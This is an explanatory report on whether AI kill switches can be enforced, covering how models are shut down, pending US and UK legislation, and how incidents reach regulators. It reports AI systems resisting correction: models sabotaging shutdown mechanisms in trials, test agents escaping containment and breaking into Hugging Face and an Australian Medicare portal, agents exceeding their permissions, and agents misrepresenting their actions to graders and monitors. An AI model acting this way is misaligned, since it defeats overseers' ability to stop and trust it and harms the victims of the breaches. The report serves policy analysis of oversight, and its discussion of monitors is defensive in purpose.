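# Can AI kill switches be enforced? Verification, tamper resistance and the limits of voluntary signals

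## What it means to switch off an AI model

An AI kill switch is any arrangement that lets people stop an AI system from running. It usually consists of software controls, written procedures, and people with the authority to use them. In 2026, legislators in the United States and Britain proposed letting governments order the companies behind the most powerful systems to use such controls. Whether anyone could enforce such an order depends a good deal on what a running model physically is.

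### Weights, training and inference

A language model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is mostly a very large file of numbers, called weights. A fairly short program uses the weights in a set sequence of multiplications and additions to turn input text into output text. Developers find the weights through training, in which a computer repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in an enormous collection, measures how wrong the prediction was, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. For a leading model, this takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. The developer periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, so that training can resume from there after a crash.

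Inference means using the finished file of weights to generate text. A server loads the weights into its chips' memory, turns the user's text into numbers and calculates a probability for every possible next fragment of text. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. This process normally leaves the weights unchanged, so a server that stops mid-sentence loses only that sentence.

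A model's weights are expensive to produce but easy to copy. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Running the model for many users requires specialised chips, which *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes typically sit in central clusters and cost more than most actors can afford. This is why so many shutdown proposals target data centres.

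Most people who use an AI model never have a copy of its weights. The operator, meaning the company that runs the model and offers it to others, keeps the weights on servers that it owns or rents. Customers use the model over the internet, through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. One copy of the weights can handle only so many requests at once, so the operator loads copies onto many groups of chips, often in several data centres and sometimes in another company's cloud. Routing software sends each request to a copy that has room. Because the copies are identical, two messages in the same conversation may go to machines in different cities. If one machine is unplugged, the software sends requests to the others. Switching off the model therefore requires stopping either every copy or the routing software.

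Many models now also work as agents, with a separate program carrying out the model's output, for example by running code or moving money. Perez (2026) emphasizes the separation between the model and this program in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machinery. A model asked to send an email produces only a request, and the email goes out only if the program that holds the account executes it. That program is conventional software, so people can stop it by revoking its password, closing the account or cutting the connection, whatever text the model produces. However, tasks the agent has already scheduled and instructions it has sent to other systems carry on after the model has stopped.

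### The meanings of "shutdown"

People use "shutdown" and "kill switch" for very different acts, which vary mainly in what they leave in place. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), the software company MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt one request, one session, one agent or a customer's entire account. The switch blocks the credentials the agent needs, but the underlying model keeps serving everyone else. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI at the inference stage, describes an off-switch with four settings: limiting the rate of requests, suspending a customer, retiring one version of a model, and closing the whole platform.

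| Act | What stops | How to undo it | Is there still a runnable copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking one account | One customer's access | Restore the account | Yes, in service for everyone else |
| Disabling one capability | One function, such as web browsing or running code | Switch it back on | Yes, in service |
| Slowing the service | Requests above a set rate | Lift the cap | Yes, in service |
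| Stopping inference | All output from the model | Load the weights onto servers again | Yes, in storage |
| Halting training | Further changes to the weights | Resume from the last checkpoint | Yes, since a checkpoint can usually run as a model |
| Cutting power | Everything on the affected machines, including unrelated work | Restore power and restart | Yes, on disk and at any other site |
| Deleting every copy of the weights | The model itself | Train again from the beginning | No, if the deletion really reached every copy |

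An operator can limit some harms without shutting a model down completely. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) matches the operator's options to the dangers they suit. A cap on requests helps when the harm depends on volume, as with mass-produced disinformation. It does little against a user who needs a single dangerous biological design, where filtering the output makes more sense. An operator can also restrict access to a list of approved customers, such as emergency services. These partial measures matter because a full shutdown can itself do harm. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, in both cases before much depended on them. A model that hospitals or power companies have built into their work is harder to withdraw, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries a sudden shutdown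 could lead to deaths.

When a developer lacks the finer controls, an order aimed at some users can cut off all of them. On 12 June 2026 the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. Perez recounts that the company had no way to separate its users by nationality and so withdrew both models from everyone. It was able to redeploy Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July because the weights had stayed in storage.

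Six of the seven acts in the table leave a copy that somebody could start again, often within hours, and the seventh hardly features in current proposals. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would require an operator under a shutdown order to preserve the weights. This is reasonable because investigators would want to examine the model, the order might turn out to be a mistake, and the bill covers only systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop. But it means the operator could quietly start running the model again, so somebody has to keep checking that it stays off.

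Cutting the power is a blunter way to switch off a model than other methods, but it is no more final. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) treats last-resort shutdown as relatively straightforward, technically, for systems confined to data centres. Open-weight models stop meeting that condition on the day they are released, because anyone may download their weights.

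### A duty, a power and a promise

A law can require a switch to exist without letting any official use it. The European Union's AI Act does roughly this. It requires providers of high-risk systems to build in a stop button or similar procedure but, as Perez notes, gives no public authority the power to invoke it. Providers therefore have a duty to keep a shutdown capability, meaning the technical ability to stop the model, whether or not anyone ever uses it.

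A government can have the power to order a shutdown even if companies have no duty to maintain the means to carry one out. One of South Korea's technology statutes lets government agencies require an emergency shutdown when lives are in imminent danger, but the minister may only recommend that companies build the means to do it. An agency could therefore lawfully order a shutdown that a company has no good way to carry out. The House bill would both require operators to maintain a shutdown capability and allow a department to order them to use it.

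A company can also promise to stop under conditions it sets itself. The leading developers' safety frameworks are promises of this kind. They cover holding back a model's development or release, and Perez found none that provides for halting a model already in operation. He also identifies a hybrid, in which the law requires a company to stop when it sees a particular danger but leaves the company to judge whether that danger is present.

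### The chain that enforcement needs

For a shutdown rule to work, someone must notice the problem, someone with authority must order a stop, the operator must carry it out, and someone else must check that it did. The operator must also be worse off if it disobeys than if it complies. Even under the most assertive proposals, the company carries out the shutdown itself. When the House bill appeared, Anadolu Agency reported that the bill would give the government no direct access to developers' servers.

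Suppose a shipping firm builds an agent on another company's AI model, and the agent starts breaking into port computers to move the firm's containers up the queue. The break-ins show up only in the shipping firm's logs. If nobody there reads them, neither the company that runs the model nor the government will know to use the kill switch, even if it works perfectly.

Suppose somebody does read them and calls the government. Two agencies might spend the weekend arguing over which of them may sign the order while the break-ins continue. Or the government might issue the order within the hour, and Calder's engineers might close the company's own interface but forget the copy that the shipping firm uses, which a cloud partner serves under a separate contract. Calder then reports in good faith that it has complied. If no inspector checks, the government closes the case based on that report. If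 an inspector finds the forgotten copy, Calder may decide to pay the fine of $5 million a day instead of shutting the copy down.

A chain of reliable links can still be unreliable. If each of the five links held 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold about 59% of the time. The links are probably not independent, which could make things worse, because a company that resents an order is also the most likely to report late and to confirm something untrue.

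Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, and settled the contested cases himself. Of the 1,213 incidents he kept, 972 (about 80%) involved no stop. In 340 of these, a stop was available but nobody used it. In another 506, the technical means existed but no one had the legal authority to compel their use. In the other 126, the technology was missing.

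These numbers need some care because a catalogue of harms will mostly miss stops that worked without incident. The figure of 506 also depends a good deal on a decision to count deepfakes and similar content as failures of law rather than of technology. For highly autonomous systems the pattern reverses, and the missing piece was technical in 30 of 35 cases. But 23 of those 30 were vehicles and robots and only six were software agents, so the record so far offers little evidence about models like Calder's.

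### Two different adversaries

Calder was careless, and then greedy. Regulators are used to dealing with operators that do not want to stop. Such an operator may have revenue at stake or a competitor close behind, or it may sincerely think the order is wrong. It can fake compliance because it owns the servers, employs the engineers and keeps the logs, but the law can still act against its bank accounts and executives. Perez compares such an operator to Volkswagen, which programmed its diesel cars to cheat on emissions tests. The cars had no part in planning this, so the authorities only had to deal with the company and the people involved. American courts imposed a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion and sent two of those people to prison.

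An AI model may itself resist being switched off. In theory, this is because a system is more likely to reach almost any goal if it keeps running. Perez describes more than 100,000 trials in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a task to finish and a shutdown mechanism that would interrupt it. Some models sabotaged the mechanism in up to 97% of runs, even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. Moving that instruction into the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing orders to the model, made most models more likely to resist.

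It is unclear how far these results apply to ordinary use. The set-ups are artificial, and models often show signs of recognising a test. In a benchmark of realistic, harmless scenarios, models resisted shutdown about 16% of the time. Perez found only two cases of resistance among his 1,213 incidents: a robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer, and a chatbot that kept returning to a political topic after its operators first tried to correct it. Neither looks much like self-preservation. He gives more weight to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents under test escaped their enclosure and compromised the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Escaping containment is different from refusing to shut down, but an agent that can do the first could plausibly do the second.

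The two adversaries call for different safeguards. Fines do not deter software, and instructions evidently do not control it reliably. Stopping a system that resists has to depend on things it cannot alter, such as narrow permissions, credentials that someone else can revoke, and a shutdown mechanism on a machine the agent cannot access. In this case the operator is an ally, and its control over the servers makes the shutdown possible.

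The same measures are close to worthless against an unwilling operator, because the operator controls all of them. Regulators then need evidence that the operator did not produce, locks that it cannot easily remove from its own hardware, and penalties large enough to change its incentives. Relying on the operator's logs is risky because the operator can edit them, and so can the AI system if it has enough access.

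## What current laws and bills require

The most detailed attempt to write a kill switch into American law is the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It would add a section to the Homeland Security Act of 2002 and put the Department of Homeland Security in charge. Lieu's office published a draft dated 13 July. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the introduced bill, and its description matches the draft on the tests for coverage, the deadline for rules, the reporting period, the maximum fines and an exclusion for incidents during testing. Details of the wording may have changed.

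The bill is not law. At the end of November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, when all unfinished bills lapse. If it lapses, he will be well placed to try again, because House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on 18 November and their party will control the House from January.

### Which companies the Kill Switch Act would cover

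The U.S. House of Representatives draft bill would apply only to large companies with expensive models. It defines an AI system as "covered technology" if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The bill would cover a company that operates such a system, or a product built on one, and offers it to others through an API, a hosted service or something similar. The company and its affiliates must also have taken in at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

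Pricing the computing at market rates is sensible because it prevents a company from avoiding the bill by owning its chips and reporting a low internal cost. The revenue test is easier to avoid, at least for a while. A start-up could spend a billion dollars training a model, release it in March and have no obligations under the bill until the following January, because it earned nothing from the technology the year before. An established company's new model might also be exempt during that period, depending on whether "such technology" means one particular system or everything of the kind that the company sells, which the draft leaves unclear. A company that keeps a powerful model for its own use might never reach $500 million in revenue from it.

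However, the bill would also cover some companies that have never trained a model, such as a cloud provider that earns enough from serving another firm's model to customers. This would help with the forgotten copy in the shipping example, because the department could send an order directly to the cloud partner. The shipping firm itself would have no obligations under the bill, since it used its agent only for its own business.

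The Secretary of Homeland Security could fix some of these gaps. The draft requires the Secretary to update both definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The Secretary must weigh the burden on small businesses, the system's relevance to national security, and how its developer makes the weights available. Depending on their view of the law, a Secretary could presumably use this discretion to narrow it or to extend it to companies that Congress never discussed. The draft itself exempts companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

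### Four abilities and one undefined term

A covered company would have to keep the technical ability to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use, and "shut down" the technology. The suspension requirement, the most specific of these, applies where the company or the Secretary has identified a risk of a serious incident, or a breach of the law or of the company's own terms of service.

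The draft never defines "shut down". The term presumably means more than stopping inference, because courts usually assume that each item in a statutory list has its own meaning. It cannot mean deleting the weights, since a company under an order has to preserve them. Halting training would be a natural meaning, but the list does not mention training. The term could also mean unloading the weights from every server, or disconnecting those servers from the internet. Without a definition, a company could confirm in good faith that it had shut a model down while its researchers kept using a copy or it trained the model's successor from the last checkpoint.

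The Secretary must also consider requiring gentler measures when writing the rules. These include slowing the service, reducing the computing power available to the model, disabling one capability, and moving operations that depend on the model to a backup or an earlier version. That last measure would matter most to a hospital or a power company. The Secretary only has to consider these measures, so a rule that left them all out would apparently still satisfy the draft.

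The draft's deadlines are as follows.

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Department issues binding rules on the four abilities | 90 days after enactment, then every year |
| Department publishes voluntary standards for shutting systems down | 180 days after enactment |
| Company reports a covered incident | 15 days after becoming aware of it |
| Company preserves evidence, notifies users and confirms compliance | "As soon as practicable" after an order |
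| Company asks the Secretary to reconsider | 48 hours after an order |
| Secretary answers | 5 days after the request; silence counts as refusal |
| Company goes to the federal appeals court in Washington | 60 days after an order |

The binding rules would arrive three months before the technical standards that might explain how to meet them, and those standards would be voluntary. Until the standards came out, each company would have to work out for itself what a working shutdown capability looks like, unless the first rules were unusually detailed. The department has to issue rules every year, so it could write the standards into the second set, but the draft does not require this.

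The draft also does not require companies to run shutdown drills. A company must "maintain" its four abilities, and the department may investigate and issue subpoenas, but the only inspection the draft requires comes after an order. A company could therefore have a switch that looks adequate in its documentation but misses a third of its servers, and the switch could go untested until it is needed.

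### When the department may order a stop

The Secretary may issue an order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a covered incident "has occurred". In the press release from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), the sponsors describe a broader power over systems that can cause catastrophic harm. Under the draft, the Secretary cannot issue an order just because a system could cause harm. If a company's tests showed that its model could bring down a power grid, the Secretary would have no authority to act until a covered incident had occurred.

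In practice this gap is narrower than it sounds, because several of the incidents on the draft's list are warning signs and not disasters. An incident qualifies if it involves any of the following:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
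- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

These tests cover events of very different severity. A model that killed nine people and did $90 million of damage would not meet the second test, while one that hid a single action from a monitoring program would meet the third even if nobody was hurt. The draft's examples of lost control include disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure, changing safety restrictions without permission, and gaining unauthorised access to the model's own weights.

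Read literally, the loss-of-control test would cover a good deal of everyday misbehaviour by AI agents. In *Cyber security*, an opinion piece about Britain's cyber law, Miller says that when his company, HelmGuard, began monitoring its own agents, it found them changing colleagues' code, skipping required reviews and installing unapproved outside software, usually 50 to 100 steps into a task. One tried to fetch secrets from live systems before the company's defences stopped it. If agents like these ran on a covered model, skipping a review might count as altering operational rules without authorisation, or only as a clumsy way of pursuing the user's goal. Depending on which reading a company chose, it could overwhelm the department with reports or file almost none.

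An order must be proportionate to the incident and may include any of the four actions. The company must then preserve the weights and the telemetry (automatic records of how the system has been running). It must also tell affected operators and users, where practicable, and confirm to the Secretary that it has carried out the order. The draft sets no time limit in hours for the stop itself, so each order would have to set its own deadline.

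Once a company confirms compliance, the department must verify it through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or some other forensic review. This is one of the better parts of the bill, since officials cannot simply take the company's word. But the duty begins only when a confirmation arrives. If the company stays silent, the department may investigate or ask the Attorney General to sue, but it does not have to do either. The draft also doesn't provide for a second inspection, continuing checks that the model stays off, an expiry date for an order, or a procedure for returning a model to service.

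A company that objects has 48 hours to petition the Secretary, the same official who issued the order, and could wait up to a week for an answer. The order remains in force in the meantime. This is harsh, but an order that an appeal could suspend would be of little use against an agent that is breaking into computers now. When the Secretary is wrong, the order harms companies and their customers.

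### Whether the Hugging Face breach would have counted

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach of Hugging Face. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An 'AI Kill Switch'*, their statement cited the breach as an example of the danger the bill is meant to address. The bill probably would not have covered the breach.

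However, a covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI attributed the breach to an internal evaluation that prompted its models to attempt advanced exploitation, so the breach began inside a test, as Broadband Breakfast points out.

There is a reasonable argument that it counted anyway. The draft defines red-teaming as structured testing that takes place in a controlled environment, simulates real-world conditions and uses adversarial methods. Once the agents had escaped into another company's computers, the environment was no longer controlled and the conditions were no longer simulated. On this reading, the exclusion did not cover what the agents did outside the test environment, so those actions were an ordinary incident.

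However, the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the draft neither defines nor limits to controlled environments. A lawyer for OpenAI could concede that the test was no longer red-teaming but argue that it was still structured testing, because the company had set it up, was running it and meant to score the results. This seems the more natural reading, even if it defeats the bill's purpose.

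A second difficulty is that the evaluation used an unreleased OpenAI model. Broadband Breakfast reads the bill as covering only systems that a company offers to others. But the draft puts that condition in its definition of the company, not its definition of the technology, so if a company qualified through its public models, the bill might also cover its private ones. Accounts also differ on which models were used. Lieu and Moran's statement named GPT-5.6 Sol, while ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* refers to a combination of OpenAI models.

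Even without these problems, the breach would have had to fit one of the four kinds of incident. OpenAI presumably did not intend the models to get into Hugging Face, which points to loss of control. But OpenAI had told the models to exploit computer systems, and they did so, although they targeted the wrong ones.

Anthropic's incidents raise a similar question. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents* recounts that a misconfiguration had left test environments connected to the open internet, and that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation. Because the environments were never controlled, the tests arguably did not meet the definition of red-teaming, although they were structured. Congress could fix this in one sentence by excluding only incidents whose effects stay inside the test environment. Without that change, the exclusion would exempt the kind of accident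 that prompted the bill.

### Other powers in Washington

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, a rival to the Kill Switch Act, in the same month. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". Unlike Lieu's draft, it would let the Secretary act before an incident and halt development as well as use. It would also create an under secretary for AI security, who could license independent organisations to assess companies. However, a power to suspend development is of limited help in an emergency unless someone has made sure that the company can stop the models it already runs.

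The two bills also differ on state regulation. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Lieu accepts that federal rules may displace state ones, but he has said he would reject a bill that stopped states from going further. In November, Trahan published an outline that would preserve more protective state laws, but the revised bill text had not been published by the end of the month.

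Other members of Congress have announced plans that range from modest to sweeping. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler want the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes technical standards for the federal government, to develop ways to discover and control AI agents. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to permanently ban the development of superintelligent AI, which would remove the need for a kill switch for such systems if everyone complied.

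The government has already brought about one shutdown without any of these laws. The June directive that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 rested on export controls, which the Commerce Department uses to keep sensitive technology from foreigners. Anthropic could not tell its users apart by nationality, but a company that could would have been able to cut off foreigners and keep serving everyone else. Export controls are therefore a poor substitute for a shutdown power, because they depend on who is using a model, and a model attacking hospitals is just as dangerous when its user is American.

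### The British amendments

The British debate has centred on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would tighten security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water and extend them to data centres. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed adding a kill switch provision to the bill as new clause 12 (NC12). Eleven other MPs signed it, including Labour members, Conservatives, a Plaid Cymru member and an independent.

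Sobel's clause, in UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), would allow regulations that let a minister direct the shutdown of a data centre or of an AI system that it serves. The minister could act before a catastrophe occurred, but would need reasonable grounds to believe that an important computer network had been compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that the result posed a catastrophic risk. Such a risk could be large-scale disruption of essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe harm to human life.

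This text handles preparation considerably better than the American one. The regulations would have to cover the equipment data centres need for a shutdown, secure channels for communicating with the minister, and regular emergency exercises. Before a data centre could resume work, its operator would have to go through a post-mortem, with an incident report and measures to prevent a recurrence. If an operator seemed likely to disobey, the regulations could let officials close the premises and turn the systems off themselves. The operator could then apply to the High Court, which could cancel the measures or order compensation. The minister would have seven days to explain a shutdown to Parliament.

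But under NC12, regulations "may" confer these powers, so a reluctant government could leave the clause unused even if Parliament passed it. The clause also covers only AI systems available to a substantial number of people in the United Kingdom or to providers of essential services. A model still in private testing, like the one at OpenAI, would fall outside it. Because the clause works through data centres, it would give a minister little control over a model that serves British users from servers in Virginia.

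The Commons had not considered the clause by 3 June. By late August the bill was in the House of Lords, and it was unclear whether its existing text covered AI companies. The UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) includes an amendment from Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones that would add "an AI product or service" to the digital services the bill regulates. They tabled it as a probing amendment, meant to make the government explain whether the bill already covered language models and agents.

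Clement-Jones also proposed a shutdown power. In early September, Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* that peers were calling for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems. Ministers seemed open to similar powers. Howse (2026) wrote in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* on 4 September that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious risks to national security.

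A week later the government rejected the kill switch. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), relaying a BBC report of 11 September, says the government reasoned that blocking a dangerous model inside Britain would do little if the same system remained available, or if others built it, elsewhere. This is a good argument against relying on a British switch to protect Britain from attackers abroad, who do not need a British data centre. It is a weaker argument against having a switch at all, because cutting off an AI agent that is corrupting patient records inside a British hospital network protects the patients whatever happens in other countries.

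An executive at the software company ThoughtSpot argues in TechRadar that large organisations run thousands of interdependent models, agents and outside services, so shutting them all down to stop one agent would do more damage than the agent. He would prefer companies to know which credentials each agent holds and to be able to revoke them individually. His objection is somewhat persuasive against Sobel's clause, which could close an entire data centre, but much less so against Lieu's draft, which requires companies to be able to suspend a single account.

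In October the government offered an alternative. AI minister Kanishka Narayan promised stronger protections and said the government would legislate "wherever necessary". ITPro reported that Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, replied that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers. On 19 October the government tabled an amendment to the bill. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is intended to help understand how AI cyber incidents occur and prevent repeats, and secondary legislation and consultation are to follow.

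*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), an opinion piece, claims that the amendment would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Miller, by contrast, finds it too timid, because it applies only when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, and most businesses never had such oversight in the first place. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of an incident that the clause would cover, he said he might have to write to her. Both critics describe a power to obtain information, but neither describes a power to stop a model.

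MPs debated the amended bill in late November. Around the start of December, ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* still called it "upcoming". The British government therefore appears likely to gain some ability to find out why an AI agent went wrong, but not the shutdown power that Sobel and Clement-Jones wanted.

### Europe's stop button and market powers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button, but the requirement does not apply yet. High-risk systems are those intended for sensitive purposes, such as hiring, credit scoring or running critical infrastructure. The requirement was supposed to take effect in August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that the Union had postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date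 is for AI built into products that other safety laws already regulate, such as machinery.

Article 14's stop button is for whoever supervises the system in use. An employer could press it to stop a program that sorts job applications, but the underlying language model would keep answering other users' requests. The button can therefore help with a faulty product, but it would do almost nothing to stop a dangerous model with millions of users.

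For those models, the Act relies on the European Commission's authority over the market. As the ThoughtSpot executive observes, Article 55, which sets safety duties for the most capable general-purpose models, contains no red button. But Article 93 allows the Commission to ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, and the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. Under the Act's original timetable, these enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

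The European Commission's power under the EU AI Act to have a model withdrawn from the European market is probably the strongest power over leading AI models that any Western government has enacted, but it was not designed for emergencies. The Commission may begin with a "structured dialogue" with the provider, which could take far longer than an incident. After a withdrawal, the provider could still run the model for customers elsewhere or for itself. The Act does not require providers to prove in advance that they could withdraw a model quickly.

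### California's "full shutdown" and other precedents

California came close to enacting a clearer duty in 2024. Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" before they began training a model that cost more than $100 million and used more than a set amount of computing. Unlike Lieu's draft, the bill defined the term. A full shutdown meant stopping the model's training and the operation of the model and every modified version, so far as the developer controlled them. The bill would also have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to be able to shut down the resources a customer was using to train or run a model, so that someone other than the developer could also stop it.

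The phrase about control was a concession to open-weight developers, who had worried that the state would hold them responsible for copies on other people's computers. The developer would mainly have decided when to shut a model down, and its safety plan would have had to describe the conditions for a full shutdown. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost without considering whether they were used in risky settings. A later California bill, Senate Bill 53, became law in 2025. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it has no shutdown clause.

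China's generative AI rules, which took effect in August 2023, let regulators suspend a service when its provider refuses to correct a violation or the violation is serious. The rules deal largely with matters such as illegal content, so it is less clear whether regulators could use them to suspend a model that behaved dangerously without breaking any. South Korea's emergency power is closer to a true kill switch because it depends on imminent danger to life rather than on a violation, but companies there have no duty to build the means to comply.

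## How an incident comes to the government's notice

The Kill Switch Act requires evidence that a covered incident has occurred before any shutdown order, and most of that evidence would be on the operator's own computers. Officials would usually see it only if someone at the company noticed the problem, understood it and reported it. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems at least twice, and both times OpenAI found out after the break-in was over.

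### From a log to an official

An operator keeps several kinds of record. Request logs show which account sent a message, when, and what the model replied. Server logs show logins, network connections and password use. An agent also has a transcript, which lists each action and often includes the model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes before it acts. Nobody could read all of this, so operators run software that looks for suspicious patterns and pages an engineer when it finds one. Some of that software is a language model that reads other models' chains of thought.

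A company that builds an agent on somebody else's model, like the shipping firm in the earlier example, also has a record of what the agent did on the company's systems. A victim may be able to see that someone broke in, but not who. The government has none of these records by default. The subpoena power in the draft from the U.S. House of Representatives would not give officials ongoing access to an operator's alerts, so they would still have to wait for a report or already suspect something.

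Even when an alert reaches the right people, they have to take it seriously. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a warning in late May, when an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages on a message board and reaching the internet without permission. The people who led the security response in early July did not realise that the board existed or understand what it meant.

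According to OpenAI's technical report, a security tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to a test of the models' hacking ability and saw that the agents were using a message board, but the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, the agents overwhelmed an internal service, and the company took it offline after another alert. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face began four days later. People at OpenAI saw these warnings and underrated them, so more alarms alone would not have fixed the problem.

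Better monitoring might still have helped. OpenAI was already using chain-of-thought monitors on much of its training and internal coding, but not on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate is probably a little generous, because OpenAI tried the monitor on an attack it already understood. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, if the June alert had counted as severe, the on-call team would have had to show it was false to keep the test running.

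### Concealment that nobody sees

The bill's trigger for concealment from a monitoring mechanism is hard to apply because successful concealment goes undetected. The department could learn only of cases in which a system evaded one mechanism but another mechanism, or a person, detected the concealment.

The July breach was partly such a case. METR, which tests AI models, investigated it with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 7% of the transcripts the team examined misrepresented, in some places, what the agent had done. The alterations the team saw were all small. OpenAI says in its technical report that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. These statements could both be true if the monitors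 read a different record or if OpenAI missed some attempts, and an official applying the bill would have to find out which explanation is correct.

The official would also have to decide whether the agents had hidden anything from a "monitoring mechanism". The agents were trying to fool the automated grader that scored the test, and OpenAI found little sign that they were trying to fool human reviewers. It is not obvious that a grader monitors anything. The agents also wrote quite openly about their plans in their chains of thought, which helped investigators. An agent that left its plans out would have been much harder to catch.

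This trigger also puts the heaviest burden on the most careful companies. An operator with two independent monitors will sometimes catch a model deceiving one of them and must then file a report, while an operator with one weak monitor will have less to report, and the draft does not require it to install a better one. California's SB 53 has a similar trigger, for models that deceive their developers to get around controls or monitoring, but limits it to deception that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. That limit filters out trivial cases but does not help regulators find hidden ones. Covering failed attempts at concealment, which the draft's wording may leave out, would be more useful because people can detect them.

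### Who knew, and when

The table gives four dates for each of four incidents involving OpenAI's agents in 2026.

| Incident | When it happened | When OpenAI knew | When a government knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in training exchange messages and reach the internet without permission | From 12 May | Late May, one team | Unknown | 5 August |
| An agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | 11 August | 10 September | 23 September |
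| Agents use accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face attack | From 9 July | 20 July for one account, unknown for the others | Unknown | 28 July |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July, from Hugging Face; unknown for OpenAI | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the first public account of the message board in its presentation at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. That was more than two months after the internal team's observation.

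The Australian case took longest to reach the public. An OpenAI agent was researching public medical spending during an internal test when it got into non-public files on a portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurer. OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, during a review of its models' past behaviour, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. The company emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, 30 days after the discovery and 84 days after the breach. OpenAI attributed the 30-day delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

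The government then caused further delay. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that OpenAI had written to a public mailbox that staff checked once a day and that tended to attract hoaxes. The agency took another five days to tell the Australian Cyber Security Centre. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, so these delays may have done little harm. If the agent had still been inside a hospital network, five days could have been disastrous. A reporting law therefore also needs an office that answers at any hour and can recognise a serious report.

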